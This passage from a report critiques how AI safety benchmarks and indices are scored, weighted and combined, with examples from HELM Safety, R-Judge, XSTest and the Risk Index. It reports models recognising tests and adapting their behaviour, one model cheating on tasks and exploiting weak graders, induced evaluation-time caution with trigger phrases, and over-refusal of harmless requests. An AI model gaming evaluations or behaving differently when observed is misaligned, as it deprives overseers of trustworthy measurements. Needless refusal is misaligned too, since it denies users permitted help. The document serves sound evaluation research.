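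Weak models also produce output that a scoring program can't read, and someone has to decide how to score it. On InjecAgent, which tests resistance to hidden instructions, Llama-3.1-8B gave a valid output in only 116 of 300 cases and resisted the attack in 32% of those. Its score rises to 74%, above Gemini 2.5 Flash's 71%, if every invalid output counts as safe, and falls to 12% if every one counts as a successful attack. Gemini 2.5 Flash scores between 70% and 71% under either rule because nearly all of its outputs were valid. Across the models, the share of valid outputs correlated with capability at 0.55, so deciding how to score invalid outputs is partly deciding how to score weak models. An index maker should publish the share of invalid outputs and the score under both rules.

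A strong model can also look unsafe because the scorer can't read its answers. The bias benchmark BBQ offers three answers to each question, so guessing would score about 0.33, and HELM Safety accepts only exact matches. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score of 0.00, which the Future of Life Institute reprints in its 2026 index, is more likely to come from answers in the wrong format than from biased answers to every question.

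### A judge that always answers "unsafe"

Constant answers can also do well, as they do on R-Judge, the test of telling safe from unsafe records of agents' actions. Its official score, F1, combines precision (the share of records labelled unsafe that really are) with recall (the share of unsafe records that the model catches):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Now take a judge that answers "unsafe" every time without reading anything. It catches every unsafe record, so its recall is 1. Its precision is simply p, the share of all records that are unsafe. Substituting these gives

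F1 = 2p / (1 + p)

In the version that Wang and colleagues used, 301 of 571 records are unsafe (p = 0.527), so a constant judge that labels every record unsafe gets F1 = 1.054 / 1.527 = 0.690. Five of the 21 real models they tested scored lower, between 0.30 and 0.57, although all five had some ability to tell safe records from unsafe ones. The constant judge's score rises with the share of unsafe records and would be 0.95 if that share were 90%.

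F1 can reward a model that calls nearly everything unsafe, because it gives no direct credit for recognising harmless records. OpenAI's o3-mini recognised 97% of the harmless records and about 55% of the unsafe ones, for an F1 of 0.702. Llama-3.1-8B recognised only 4% of the harmless records because it called nearly everything unsafe, yet its results imply an F1 of about 0.70 too. Balanced accuracy, the average of the two recognition rates, separates the models, with 0.76 for o3-mini and 0.52 for Llama-3.1-8B.

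R-Judge's apparent correlation with capability also depends on the metric. For each metric, the table shows what two judges that each give the same verdict on every case would score, and how the scores of 20 real models correlated with their scores on two exams.

| Metric | Always "unsafe" | Always "harmless" | Correlation with MMLU | Correlation with GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.69 | 0 | +0.76 | +0.62 |
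| Balanced accuracy | 0.50 | 0.50 | +0.71 | +0.49 |
| Recall (unsafe records recognised) | 1 | 0 | +0.40 | +0.32 |
| Specificity (harmless records recognised) | 0 | 1 | +0.16 | +0.07 |

All four rows come from the same answers by the same models. An index maker who keeps only indicators with a correlation below 0.40 would keep specificity and drop balanced accuracy. That is a bad trade, because a judge can get perfect specificity by never raising an alarm. Specificity largely measures how readily a model says "unsafe", and there is no strong reason for that to depend on capability. Telling safe records from unsafe ones takes understanding, so a metric that measures this well will correlate with capability to some extent. Even where that correlation is an error, switching to a metric that a model can ace by always giving the same answer doesn't solve the problem.

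Evaluators can easily check any indicator by adding dummy models to the ranking: one that refuses everything, one that agrees to everything, one that always gives the same verdict and one that outputs nonsense. This doesn't require running a real model, since the scores usually follow from the scoring rules. On AgentHarm, the dummy that refuses everything and the one that outputs nonsense would tie for first place with perfect scores.

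### Refusing everything

A model that refuses everything would also get full marks on AIR-Bench. All 5,694 requests were checked to confirm that they are real violations, so the test includes nothing a model should answer.

XSTest, one of the five parts of HELM Safety, is designed to detect over-refusal, which is when a model refuses harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. For example, a model might refuse to answer "How do I kill a Python process?", an ordinary programming question, because it contains the word "kill". XSTest also includes harmful requests, so a model can't score well by complying with everything.

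In the 2026 AI Safety Index data, GLM-5.1, from the Chinese company Z.ai, has the best AIR-Bench score of the eight models and by far the worst XSTest score (the next worst is 0.75). The table compares GLM-5.1 with two other models and adds two more tests of harmful requests.

| Model | AIR-Bench | XSTest | HarmBench | SimpleSafetyTests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 0.94 | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
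| GPT-5.5 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.40 | 0.94 | 0.47 | 0.91 |

The obvious reading is that GLM-5.1 refuses too much, and Wang and colleagues' results on older models give this some support. In their XSTest runs, every model refused at least 83% of harmful requests, but refusals of harmless ones ranged from 0% to 60%. Low XSTest scores therefore tend to come from refusing harmless requests.

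GLM-5.1 can't be refusing everything. A model that refused everything would score close to 1.00 on SimpleSafetyTests, which consists of plainly dangerous requests, and GLM-5.1 has the lowest score of the eight on that test. It also scored a perfect 1.00 on BBQ, which is impossible without answering the questions. It may be strict about the kinds of request in AIR-Bench and lax about others, or the graders may have marked down its XSTest answers for some reason other than refusal. The share of harmless XSTest requests that it refused would largely settle this, but the Future of Life Institute publishes only the combined score.

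These data also don't show that strict models must refuse harmless requests. GPT-5.5 scores almost as high as GLM-5.1 on AIR-Bench and more than twice as high on XSTest. Across all eight models, the rank correlation between the two tests is −0.20, and leaving out GLM-5.1 changes it to +0.23. Mistral Large 3 has the opposite weakness from GLM-5.1. It refuses only 40% of the requests in AIR-Bench, but its XSTest score of 0.94 equals GPT-5.5's, so XSTest alone would make it look like one of the safer models.

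An index that includes a refusal test should therefore pair it with a test of harmless requests. A simple way to combine them is to average the share of harmful requests refused and the share of harmless requests answered, as balanced accuracy does for R-Judge. A model that refuses everything then scores 0.50, and so does one that answers everything. The harmless requests must be the kind that models tend to refuse. AgentHarm's harmless tasks are unsuitable because Andriushchenko and colleagues deliberately wrote them to avoid refusals, and the models almost never refused them.

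Wang and colleagues used XSTest to check whether over-refusal explained the AgentHarm scores. After adjusting for capability, the correlation between AgentHarm scores and over-refusal across 17 models was −0.01. Over-refusal therefore probably doesn't explain the ranking as a whole, although 17 models are too few to rule out a moderate effect. It may still have raised the score of Claude 3 Haiku, which came second on AgentHarm and refused 60% of the harmless XSTest requests.

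### Models that recognise a test

Even a sound scoring rule gives misleading results if a model behaves differently in a test than in real use. This can confound a ranking with capability, because more capable models seem better at noticing that they are in a test.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), the most careful recent measurement, showed 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use to 12 models and asked them which were which. The models' AUROC scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. AUROC is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5. In each of the three closed families, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest model scored highest.

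This is an upper estimate of what the models notice, because each was prompted to look for signs of a test. Training may also make them think about tests unprompted. OpenAI found that o3 and later models reasoned more about grading and oversight as training aimed at capabilities went on. Vincent Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the American level within a few months.

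Differences in how often models recognise tests could distort a ranking. Suppose two models both misbehave in 20% of real tasks, but the weaker one recognises 20% of tests and the stronger one 80%. If a model never misbehaves in a test it recognises, the measured rates are 0.80 × 20% = 16% for the weaker model and 0.20 × 20% = 4% for the stronger. The stronger model looks four times as safe, though users would see no difference. But a model might also treat nothing in a test as real and misbehave more, say in 40% of the tests it recognises. The measured rates then become 24% and 36%, and the stronger model looks worse.

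There is evidence for both directions. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported in the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025) that covert harmful behaviour increases when researchers suppress a model's awareness of being tested and decreases when they increase that awareness. But Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found the opposite pattern at OpenAI when they compared how agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real situations. All six models behaved worse in the tests, and the gap was largest for those that most often misstated the test's purpose.

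The follow-up experiment helps to explain this. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference to its results. Telling it what the test measured improved them substantially, and telling it something false made them substantially worse. A model's results may therefore depend less on whether it recognises a test than on whether it guesses what the testers want.

A small experiment on two Anthropic models fits this explanation. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) gave Claude models a task where they could cheat, with and without the opening line "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." The line reduced cheating from 34% to 7% of runs for Claude Fable 5.2, but only from 57% to 53% for Fable 5.1. It includes a hint about what the test measures, which may be why it worked on Fable 5.2 when simply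 disclosing the test had little effect in OpenAI's experiment. The result comes from one task and a few days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative.

If it holds up, it would seriously affect a ranking. A hypothetical third model that cheats in 20% of runs whatever the prompt says would rank above Fable 5.2 in a test that looks like ordinary work and below it in one that is obviously a test. In peralice's wider set of tasks, Fable 5.2 cheated about a third as often as the next best model, Claude Opus 5.5. But it did cheat on a task that wasn't built as a trap, and peralice's overall impression was that it lies and exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 does.

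OpenAI acknowledged in December 2026 that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes the methods the company uses besides fixed tests, including monitoring during training and internal use, simulated deployment, and adversarial audits.

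Adjusting safety scores for test recognition, as one would for capability, isn't practical yet. Li and colleagues found that a set of questions chosen to suit one model can understate another model's AUROC for test recognition by up to 0.08, which is more than the gap between the best Anthropic and OpenAI models they tested (0.89 and 0.83). Counting how often models mention a test in their reasoning is also unreliable, because a model can notice a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) looked for such remarks in six open models' answers to MASK, the honesty test in the Center for AI Safety's Risk Index, and found none in at least 93.9% of each model's outputs.

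The most direct check is to compare test results with behaviour in real use, and Hsu and Arnesen say that OpenAI has begun to track the gap between them. Outside index makers have no access to records of real use, but they can run each test three times, once with no announcement, once telling the model that it is being tested and once telling it what the test measures. If a model's rank changes between versions, they should publish all of its scores.

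## Deciding whether several safety scores can become one number

A company can add largely unrelated costs, such as rent and wages, because both are in dollars. An index of total risk could likewise add its indicators if each one estimated expected harm. But most safety benchmarks report pass-or-fail rates, and a 5% failure rate on questions about nerve gas does not represent the same expected harm as a 5% rate of flattering the user.

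Index makers usually justify averaging safety scores by saying that the scores all reflect one underlying property, just as marks in algebra and geometry both reflect skill at mathematics. If so, the average measures that property better than any single test does. An index maker can check whether this holds for safety benchmarks by looking at how their scores correlate.

### Factor analysis

Factor analysis looks for a small number of unobserved properties, called factors, that would account for the correlations among many tests. The simplest version has one factor:

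standardised score = loading × factor + remainder

The loading is the correlation between the test and the factor. The remainder is what is specific to that test, including noise. If the remainders are unrelated, two tests can correlate only through the factor, and their correlation equals the product of their loadings. Three tests with loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 should have pairwise correlations of 0.72, 0.63 and 0.56. The factor accounts for a share of each test's variance equal to its squared loading, for an average of (0.81 + 0.64 + 0.49) / 3 = 65%. If the second and third tests did not correlate, no single factor could reproduce all three correlations, and the analyst would need a second one.

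A loading can also be negative, in which case a high score on the test means a low position on the factor.

Finding a single factor would not prove that the factor is safety. For example, a one-factor model would perfectly fit the invented indicators described earlier that all share a capability term, but the factor would be mostly capability.

### Item response theory

Item response theory works on individual test questions, called items, instead of total scores. Psychologists developed it for exams. In the two-parameter version,

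probability of a safe answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (θ − b)))

where θ is the model's position on the scale, b is the item's difficulty and a is its discrimination. The usual name for θ is "ability", but on a refusal test it means only how readily the model refuses. A model whose θ equals b has a 50% chance of answering safely. Discrimination is how sharply that chance changes around b.

Suppose an item has a difficulty of 1 and a discrimination of 2. For a model with θ = 1.5, the exponent is −2 × 0.5 = −1, so the probability of a safe answer is 1 / (1 + 0.37) = 0.73. For a model with θ = 0.5, it is 0.27. If the discrimination were only 0.5, the probabilities would be 0.56 and 0.44, and the item would be much less useful for telling the two models apart.

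*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) fitted this formula separately to six safety benchmarks. Ranking models by θ gave almost the same order as ranking them by plain scores, with a correlation of at least 0.97 on every benchmark. The main difference was near the top of the scale. On a set of 1,000 attack prompts from Anthropic, 67 of 77 models scored above 0.95, but their θ ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. That separation depends on few answers, since a score of 0.957 means about 43 unsafe answers and 0.999 means one.

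The formula also helps identify models that a single score describes badly. A model that fails easy items but passes hard ones has an improbable pattern of answers, even if its total looks normal. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, tested this by instructing models to be as cautious as possible during an evaluation. With a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of ordinary models, they caught 90% of runs where the extra caution applied to only one category of harm, and 97% of those where a trigger phrase set it off. When the model was cautious on every item, they caught only 35%, because its answers looked like those of an ordinary, stricter model.

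### Three factors in eight benchmarks

The same study is the largest test so far of whether safety benchmarks share a single factor. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected answers from up to 192 chat models on eight benchmarks. They estimated each model's θ on every benchmark, then ran a factor analysis on the 134 models that had a valid score for every item.

One factor explained 47% of the variance in the safety benchmark scores and reproduced their correlations poorly. Two factors explained 69% but still fell short of the conventional standard for a good fit. Three factors explained 77% and met it. In the Safetywashing study, a single principal component captured 70.8% of the variance in chat models' scores on 12 capability benchmarks. That figure is not strictly comparable with the 47%, because a principal component always captures at least as much variance as a factor, but safety benchmarks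 appear to have much less in common than capability benchmarks do.

| Factor | Benchmark | What a high score rewards | Grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench | Refusing harmful requests | Language model |
| | SORRY-Bench | Refusing harmful requests | Language model |
| | Adversarial Humanities Benchmark | Refusing harmful requests | Language model |
| | OR-Bench-Hard (negative loading) | Answering harmless requests that look harmful | Language model |
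| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | Smaller trained model |
| | Do-Not-Answer | Refusing harmful requests | Smaller trained model |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench | Refusing harmful requests | Search for set phrases |
| | Health-ORSC | Handling risky health requests safely | Search for set phrases |

Strictness and truthfulness were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.01. Strictness and contextual harm correlated at 0.65.

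The names of the second and third factors only loosely describe the benchmarks in them. Do-Not-Answer and AdvBench both test whether a model refuses harmful requests, yet neither is grouped with the other refusal tests. The three groups in the table exactly match the three kinds of grader, which may explain why. Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks with the same grading method tend to rank models alike, so some of the separation may come from the graders rather than the models' behaviour. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues describe the names as summaries that still need validation, and accept that their data don't clearly show whether there are two factors or three.

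The case against a single factor is stronger. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench scores correlate at 0.89, but both correlate negatively with OR-Bench-Hard, at between −0.77 and −0.67. Models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones. Language models grade all three benchmarks, so the type of grader can't explain the negative correlations.

These refusal tests share a common factor, so an index maker could reasonably give each model a single score for strictness. That score would not measure safety, because a model can be too strict as well as too lax.

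### Averaging tests that oppose each other

The effect of this opposition on an index depends on which tests the index includes. Suppose HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlate at 0.89 with each other and, to take the middle of the reported range, at −0.72 with OR-Bench-Hard. An index maker who standardises the scores and averages them with equal weights would get these correlations:

| Tests in the index | Correlation with HarmBench | Correlation with OR-Bench-Hard |
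|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, SORRY-Bench | 0.97 | −0.74 |
| HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, OR-Bench-Hard | 0.85 | −0.32 |
| HarmBench, OR-Bench-Hard | 0.37 | 0.37 |

An index without the over-refusal test strongly rewards strict refusal, and models that answer harmless requests tend to rank low on it. GLM-5.1, which scores high on AIR-Bench but poorly on XSTest, would benefit from such an index. Adding one over-refusal test to two refusal tests doesn't fully correct this. In the second row, models that do better on OR-Bench-Hard still tend to rank lower on the index, even though OR-Bench-Hard is one of the index's three tests.

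Averaging one test of refusing harmful requests with one test of answering harmless ones cancels out strictness, so the index mostly measures how well a model tells the two kinds of request apart. This is closer to what most people mean by safety, but the average varies little between models. If the two standardised scores have a correlation of −0.72, their average has a variance of (1 + 1 − 1.44) / 4 = 0.14. If 10% of each test's variance is noise, the noise in the average has a variance of (0.1 + 0.1) / 4 = 0.05, which is more than a third of the total. The index therefore needs longer tests to rank models reliably. The two scores should also appear beside it, because a middling average can't show whether a model is too strict, too lax or mediocre on both tests.

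### Agent benchmarks that rank the same models differently

Safety scores for agents show even less sign of a common property. Wang and colleagues report results for the same 18 models on R-Judge (judging records of agents' actions), InjecAgent (resisting hidden instructions) and AgentHarm (not carrying out harmful tasks). The table gives the ranks of five of these models, using balanced accuracy for R-Judge.

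| Model | R-Judge | InjecAgent | AgentHarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1 | 12 | 8 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 15 | 1 | 13 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 18 | 11 | 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 8 | 4 | 16 |
| Nova Lite | 2 | 5 | 5 |

In the published scores for all 18 models, the rank correlation is about 0.33 between R-Judge and InjecAgent, −0.10 between R-Judge and AgentHarm, and −0.24 between InjecAgent and AgentHarm. With so few models, none of these is distinguishable from zero. Amazon's Nova Lite has the best average of the three scores (0.81, against 0.80 for o3-mini) but doesn't have the best score on any of them. If R-Judge were scored by the share of harmless records recognised instead of by balanced accuracy, o3-mini would have the best average.

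This disagreement means that a buyer can't use one benchmark as a substitute for another. Wang and colleagues point out that it doesn't make any of them invalid, because the benchmarks test different behaviours. A standard check for the number of factors found none in their data, but they draw no conclusion from this because 18 models are too few.

Another of their early correlations disappeared as they added models. The correlation between AgentHarm safety and the share of harmless R-Judge records a model recognised as harmless went from −0.64 with the first seven models to +0.02 with 18. The early result suggested that models that avoid harmful tasks also raise more false alarms, which is plausible because strict chat models refuse more harmless requests. Wang and colleagues then drew random sets of seven from the 18, and a quarter of these sets had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either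 direction. Two unrelated rankings of seven models would produce correlations that large about as often. The result for 18 models is also unstable. Leaving out one developer moves it to between −0.22 and +0.39, depending on the developer.

*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* reports similar disagreement among newer models. Besides AgentHarm and InjecAgent, the paper uses AgentDojo, another test of hidden instructions, and ODCV-Bench, which measures how often an agent breaks ethical, legal or safety rules to meet a performance target. Eleven models had results on all four. Agreement among the rankings, measured by Kendall's W, was 0.10. W is 1 when every benchmark ranks the models identically and averages 0.25 for four unrelated rankings. The paper concludes that the rankings agree no more than random ones would.

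That conclusion is less secure than it looks. Ten of the eleven models had a perfect score on InjecAgent, so it barely distinguishes between them. Every AgentDojo attack succeeded against GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but no InjecAgent attack did, although both benchmarks test resistance to hidden instructions. Grok 4.20 did best of the eleven on AgentDojo and worst on the other three benchmarks. These results would make more sense if the AgentDojo scores were inverted.

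The paper treats the results as genuine and argues that the models' order is consistent across AgentDojo's simulated workplaces, but reversed scores would be just as consistent. This possible error greatly affects W. Calculated from the published scores with a correction for ties, W is 0.19, but it rises to 0.56 if the AgentDojo scores are reversed, and chance alone would rarely produce a value that high. Until someone checks the AgentDojo scores, Wang and colleagues' results are the better evidence that agent benchmarks disagree.

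### One number or a profile

The alternative to a single number is a profile, which reports each score, or small group of related scores, separately. A single number still has advantages. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded companies' published plans for managing severe risks and gave each an overall percentage, from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted all the best practices already in use at its peers would score 54%. This comparison shows that companies could do much better without inventing anything new, which would be harder to see in a long list of separate grades.

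A single grade also puts pressure on companies. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) lists recommendations for individual companies alongside their recent progress. Few people outside the industry will read those recommendations, but a headline about a C+ reaches customers and politicians, which gives the company a reason to act on the recommendations. A rough overall grade may also be better than none for a buyer who lacks the time or expertise to interpret a dozen benchmarks.

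The main drawback of combining safety scores into one number is that it hides trade-offs, such as the one between strictness and over-refusal, and developers can exploit this. An average also counts the same behaviour more than once when its benchmarks overlap, as HarmBench and SORRY-Bench largely do.

Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker is an example of a profile. Its front page lists separate percentages for each model, including these:

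| Model | Chemical weapons safeguards broken | Biological weapons safeguards broken | Cheating on tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

The first two columns give the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds, and the third gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated. All three put the models in the same order, so any weighted average would too. The profile also shows how far apart the models are on each measure. Gemini 4 Neon's biological safeguards failed about twice as often as GPT-6.2 Astra's, but Gemini cheated ten times as often. A company that leaves agents to work unsupervised would care more about the cheating than a company that runs a public chatbot would.

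The order changes on other benchmarks, such as resistance to hidden instructions. The profile also shows gaps in the evidence. Gray Swan had tested 54 models on the two weapons benchmarks but only 20 on cheating, and it had 16 results for GPT-6.2 Astra against eight for Gemini 4 Neon. An overall score would have to deal with these gaps somehow, and readers might never notice them.

Publishing a profile doesn't stop others from reducing it to one number. The article that InternetUA republished led with cheating, and so did Cawley's (2026) TechRadar report, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. Cheating is an important problem, but a headline ranking based on it doesn't cover chemical weapons or hidden instructions. If an index maker offers no summary, journalists will choose their own, which is a fair argument for publishing a carefully built summary along with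 the profile.

A reasonable compromise is to average only benchmarks that measure the same thing and to publish those averages side by side. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues recommend reporting separate scores where benchmarks fall into separate factors, and justifying the weights in any overall score. This doesn't require much testing. They reduced their eight benchmarks to three tests of 25 items each, less than 2% of the original items, and the short tests ranked models on the three factors much as the full set did, with correlations of 0.94, 0.83 and 0.89.

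If the index maker also wants an overall ranking, they can check how much it depends on the weights by counting the pairs in which one model does at least as well as the other on every benchmark. No choice of positive weights can put that model behind. Among the 18 agent models that Wang and colleagues compared, 38 of the 153 pairs meet this condition, about a quarter, which is what three unrelated rankings would produce. In the other 115 pairs, the index maker can put either model ahead by changing the weights.

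## How scaling, missing data, weights and averaging change the ranking

Once the tests are fixed, an index maker still has to put their scores on a common scale, deal with gaps in the data, choose weights and pick a way of averaging. The Center for AI Safety's Risk Index is small enough to follow these choices by hand. It takes the plain average of six tests, and a lower figure means a safer model. The Future of Life Institute printed these results for eight models in July 2026:

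| Model | Agent Red Teaming | Virology | Miscalibration | MASK | MACHIAVELLI | TextQuests | Average | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 44.5 | 42.3 | 28.1 | 17.1 | 56.0 | 20.8 | 34.8 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41.5 | 84.0 | 41.9 | 9.9 | 52.0 | 24.4 | 42.3 | 2 |
| Grok 4.3 | 90.1 | 43.9 | 42.5 | 48.3 | 53.7 | 3.9 | 47.1 | 3 |
| GLM-5.1 | 75.8 | 98.4 | 58.5 | 15.8 | 56.6 | 22.0 | 54.5 | 4 |
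| Qwen 3.6 Max Preview | no result | 99.5 | 66.3 | 38.5 | 60.1 | 17.2 | 56.3 | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.0 | 99.5 | 50.3 | 53.8 | 55.7 | 18.8 | 57.7 | 6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 90.9 | 100.0 | 57.1 | 32.6 | 54.6 | 26.2 | 60.2 | 7 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 90.9 | 100.0 | 80.5 | 58.6 | 66.1 | 19.5 | 69.3 | 8 |
| Highest minus lowest | 49.4 | 57.7 | 52.4 | 48.7 | 14.1 | 22.3 | | |

The virology test contains expert questions that a model should refuse because the answers could help someone misuse a virus. The reported figure must be the share of questions that a model does not refuse, since low figures count as safe, although the institute describes it as the refusal rate. Miscalibration is the gap between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions. MASK measures lying under pressure, and MACHIAVELLI measures deception in text games.

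The printed averages agree with the individual scores. Qwen's is an average of five scores, because it has no result for Agent Red Teaming.

### Effective weights

All six tests have the same weight on paper, one sixth. But the models differ by almost 58 points on virology and by only 14 on MACHIAVELLI, so virology does far more to separate them. The effective weight of an indicator is how much it actually moves the ranking. One way to measure it is to split the variance of the index among the indicators:

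effective weight = weight × correlation with the index × (spread of the indicator / spread of the index)

where spread means standard deviation. Among the seven models with complete results, virology has a spread of 26.6 and a correlation of 0.78 with the index, which itself has a spread of 11.7. The effective weight of virology is therefore 1/6 × 0.78 × 26.6 / 11.7 = 0.30. MACHIAVELLI has a spread of only 4.6, and its effective weight is 0.04.

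The usual remedy is to normalise each test's scores first, so that the safest model on that test gets 0 and the least safe gets 1. The last column of the table shows the resulting effective weights.

| Test | Weight on paper | Correlation with the index | Effective weight | Effective weight after normalising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 17% | 0.78 | 30% | 23% |
| Agent Red Teaming | 17% | 0.77 | 23% | 20% |
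| Miscalibration | 17% | 0.95 | 22% | 20% |
| MASK | 17% | 0.67 | 19% | 17% |
| MACHIAVELLI | 17% | 0.66 | 4% | 16% |
| TextQuests | 17% | 0.13 | 1% | 4% |

Normalising gives MACHIAVELLI nearly an equal share of the index's variance but does little to raise TextQuests' share. TextQuests scores are almost unrelated to scores on the other five tests, which tend to correlate with one another and so together outweigh it. For TextQuests to account for a sixth of the variance in the normalised index, it would need a nominal weight of about 29%, with 14% for each of the others.

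This problem is common in older indices too. In *Ratings and rankings*, Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011) examined six of them, including the United Nations' Human Development Index and two university league tables. In many cases, the importance the makers declared for an indicator was very different from its actual importance. Correlations among the indicators often meant that no set of nonnegative weights could achieve the declared importance.

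Paruolo and his co-authors measured an indicator's importance by the correlation ratio, which is the share of the index's variance that would disappear, on average, if all entries had the same value on that indicator. If the index's relation to the indicator is linear, this ratio equals their squared correlation. By this measure, miscalibration is the most important test in the Risk Index (0.90), followed by virology (0.61). Yet leaving miscalibration out changes no model's rank, because the other tests put the models in much the same order.

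Leaving out virology drops Grok 4.3 from third place to fifth and shrinks Claude Opus 4.7's lead over GPT-5.5 from 7.5 points to 0.6. Grok ranks third largely because it refused more than half of the virology questions, while five of the other seven models refused almost none. An index maker should calculate effective weights and also leave out one test at a time, because an indicator can agree closely with an index without affecting the ranking.

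Effective weights can also change between editions of an index even if the formula doesn't. HELM Safety gives each of its five benchmarks a weight of 20%. In the scores that the Future of Life Institute copied in November 2025, HarmBench accounted for 82% of the variance among six models. The bias benchmark BBQ accounted for only 5%, because all six models scored between 0.93 and 0.99 on it. In the 2026 scores, HarmBench accounts for 33% and BBQ for 48%, excluding Gemini 3.1 Pro, which has a doubtful score of zero. BBQ now has the most influence on the ranking, although it correlates more closely with reasoning skill than with other tests of bias.

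### Whether to aim for equal effective weights

Equal effective weights aren't always desirable. In *Step 5*, a set of training slides from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Kovacic explains that a weight can mean either the importance of an indicator or the rate at which one indicator can be traded for another. In a plain average of raw scores, one point on virology offsets one point on MACHIAVELLI. After normalising, one point on MACHIAVELLI offsets 57.7 / 14.1 = 4.1 points on virology.

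Averaging raw scores and rescaling them first both set an exchange rate between harms, and usually nobody has chosen it. Rescaling can push models that barely differ in deception far apart in the ranking, and it magnifies the noise in that small difference. Raw scores would be right, and their unequal effective weights harmless, if one point meant the same amount of harm on every test. But nothing suggests that answering 1% more virology questions does as much harm as one extra point on a score for text games. An index maker would do better to decide on the exchange rate first, by asking how many points on one test would justify a point on another, and to publish the resulting effective weights.

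An indicator's weight can differ from its importance in the index. *Weights and importance in composite indicators* (Becker, Saisana and colleagues, 2017) offers tools for closing this gap, including a search for weights that give each indicator its intended importance. These weights depend on the entries in the table, so the index maker needs to recalculate them whenever the table changes.

Normalising by the best and worst models also makes the ranking depend on which models are included. Mistral Large 3 has the worst score on MACHIAVELLI, at 66.1. Without it, the worst would be Qwen's 60.1, and the range would shrink from 14.1 points to 8.1. In the normalised index of all eight models, where lower scores are better, Qwen ranks just ahead of DeepSeek V4 Pro (0.696 against 0.701). Removing Mistral and normalising again puts Qwen clearly behind DeepSeek (0.85 against 0.77), although neither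 model's results have changed.

Normalising with fixed limits avoids this problem. *Global Index on Responsible AI* (Adeleke, Adams and colleagues, 2026) describes an index that ranks 135 countries on how responsibly they govern AI. It normalises its policy indicators by the lowest and highest scores the rules allow, 0 and 22, whatever the countries scored. The Risk Index effectively does the same, because its raw scores already run from 0 to 100. With fixed limits, however, effective weights stay unequal when models use only a small part of the scale.

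The country index keeps some of this imbalance. An audit found that its indicator for fairness and non-discrimination correlated 0.93 with its group of indicators, while the one for environmental impact correlated only 0.70. The team could have shifted weight from the first to the second, but kept equal weights because they are simpler to explain. That choice is defensible because readers can see the remaining imbalance in the published correlations.

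### Whether miscalibration improves with accuracy

Miscalibration correlates strongly with the rest of the Risk Index, so its own link with capability matters. On Humanity's Last Exam, each model states a confidence between 0% and 100% with every answer (*Humanity's Last Exam*, 2025). A model that always states the same high confidence lowers its calibration error just by getting more answers right, as with the invented overconfidence indicator.

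Real models come close to this pattern. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard reports accuracy and calibration error for 53 models, and the rank correlation between the two is −0.86. The table compares the models at the top and bottom of the list.

| Models | Average accuracy | Average calibration error | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten most accurate | 42.2 | 44.1 | 86.3 |
| Ten least accurate | 4.6 | 83.3 | 87.9 |

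For an overconfident model, the sum is roughly its average stated confidence. This sum is almost the same for both groups, so the best models seem to be about as confident as the worst. Their errors seem to be lower mainly because they answer more questions correctly.

A less accurate model doesn't have to have a higher calibration error. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) points out that a model could get every answer wrong and still have a calibration error of zero, by stating 0% confidence each time. Calibration error also varies a lot among accurate models. The second and third models on the leaderboard are right 46.5% and 46.4% of the time, but their calibration errors are 20 and 51 points. Among the eleven most accurate models with both figures, the rank correlation between accuracy and calibration error is only −0.22, though such a narrow range of accuracy would weaken any correlation.

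*ConfidenceBench* (2026) also separates accuracy from calibration. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most accurate model, but Claude Opus 4.6 was the best calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.103. A human tester who got only 70.5% of the questions right nearly matched it at 0.105.

Across a wide range of models, the miscalibration test mostly measures knowledge, though among the strongest models it probably measures something more useful. The eight models in the Risk Index vary enough for this problem to matter. Their miscalibration has a capability correlation of 0.67, assuming again that Mistral Large 3 is the least capable. An index of propensity should compare calibration at equal accuracy or leave it out. An index maker would lose little by leaving it out, because the order of these eight models would stay the same.

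### Missing data

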